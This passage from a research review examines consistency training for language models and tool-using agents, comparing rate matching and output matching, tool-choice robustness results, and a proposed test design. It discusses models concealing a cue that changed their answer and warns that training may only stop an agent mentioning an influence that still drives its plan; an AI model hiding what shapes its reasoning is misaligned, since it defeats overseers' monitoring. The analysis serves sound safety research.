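where $T_i$ is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives that answer 40 percent of the time with the cue and 5 percent without it. A response that follows the suggestion gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. As the two rates approach each other, the rewards shrink toward zero. The model can write whatever it likes about the cue, because only the answer affects the reward.

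The test used Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, with one kind of cue in training and five others held out. Output matching reduced the influence of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the held-out cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching produced a clear average improvement with gpt-oss-20b.

Imran and colleagues measured concealment on questions where adding the cue changed the model's answer to the suggested one. Matching outputs made both models mention the cue much less often on these questions. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any held-out cue, although gpt-oss-20b did mention the trained cue less.

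This measure could show fewer mentions of the cue even if the model conceals nothing. Some answers would have changed on a second run anyway, and a model has no reason to mention a cue that had no effect. As training removes the changes that the cue caused, these chance changes make up a larger share of the changes that remain. But this can't easily explain the results for Llama, because the two methods reduced the influence of held-out cues equally and only output matching reduced mentions of them.

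Rate matching could be a good fit for plan stability because the developer chooses what must stay the same. For a support agent, the program could mark whether the agent canceled without checking identity and leave harmless look-ups free to vary. The method can also use the lowest rate among several wordings as its target. If the agent skipped the check in 0, 10 and 40 percent of runs under three wordings, training would push all three rates toward zero. This would avoid spreading a fault from one bad wording, but it would not remove a fault that appears under every wording. Imran and colleagues describe this option but tested only a single reference prompt. Rate matching also requires many samples, with 16,384 responses for 64 training questions. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, it was no more selective than the other methods.

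### From single answers to agents

*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) is the closest application of consistency training to agents. It trains models to choose tools in the same way when the tools' names and order change. The correct call contains a different name in each version, so a saved response can't serve as the target. The paper instead compares the model's probabilities of choosing equivalent tools.

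The training also includes a worse version of each tool, for instance one described as slower or out of date. The model has to treat a renamed tool like the original but avoid the worse version, so it can't succeed by ignoring descriptions.

The table shows the percentage of correct tool calls on 2,501 single-turn requests. The changed versions contain typos, misleading extra tools, or a cheaper or faster alternative. None of these changes appeared in training.

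| Training | Qwen2.5 3B, original | Qwen2.5 3B, changed | Qwen3.5 4B, original | Qwen3.5 4B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Varied tools | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Varied tools and consistency | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

Most of the gain came from training on varied tools and replacing their names with neutral labels. Consistency training added only 1 to 2 points, and in the robot experiment by Li and colleagues it added no measurable gain. The worse twins mattered more. When a request asked for the cheaper or faster tool, removing them lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 53.6 to 48.1 percent, while removing the consistency term lowered it to 51.7 percent.

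On the multi-turn tasks of τ²-bench, the consistency-trained version of Qwen3.5 4B had the smallest gap between original and changed tools, but the model with standard training succeeded more often in every condition. A developer who looked only at the gap would have picked the less capable agent.

The method also leaves out parts of a plan that matter for safety. It compares which tool the agent calls but not the arguments, such as which account to cancel. When the available tools differ, it averages the agent's choices over a whole response, so it can't distinguish checking a customer's identity before canceling the account from checking it afterwards.

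High consistency on single answers wouldn't guarantee a stable plan. If an irrelevant change altered 2 percent of an agent's decisions independently, it would alter at least one decision in 45 percent of 30-step runs ($1 - 0.98^{30}$). Some of those changes would be harmless, but others would lead the agent into situations its training didn't cover. A limited search found no experiment that applies consistency training to reworded requests and then compares agents' whole plans.

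### What a fair test would need

A fair test would extend paired testing to the training itself, using irrelevant and relevant changes of the same form. For the support agent, the pairs might look like this:

| Part of the input | Irrelevant change | Relevant change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "End my plan" | "Pause my plan" |
| Added remark | The customer is on a train | The account is the customer's sister's |
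| Tool description | The cancel tool has a new name | The cancel tool now also deletes past invoices |
| Company policy | The rules are in a different order | Cancellation now needs a second confirmation |

A test of consistency training should include kinds of change and positions in the prompt that didn't appear in training. As in other tests of plan stability, it should run each version more than once and record the agent's important actions. It should also check the agent's written reasoning, because training may have only stopped the agent from mentioning a change that still affects its plan.

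Comparing four groups of agents would help show what consistency training adds. The first would train on their own responses to unaltered requests, since that alone can change behavior. The second would train on altered requests paired with correct actions, which may provide most of the benefit. The third would train for consistency on irrelevant changes only, and the fourth would train on both relevant and irrelevant changes. If the fourth group handled relevant changes better than the third without becoming less stable under irrelevant ones, it would have learned something about what to ignore.

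When a change to the request is relevant, the agent's response to the original request is the wrong training target, so a person or a reliable program has to supply the right one.
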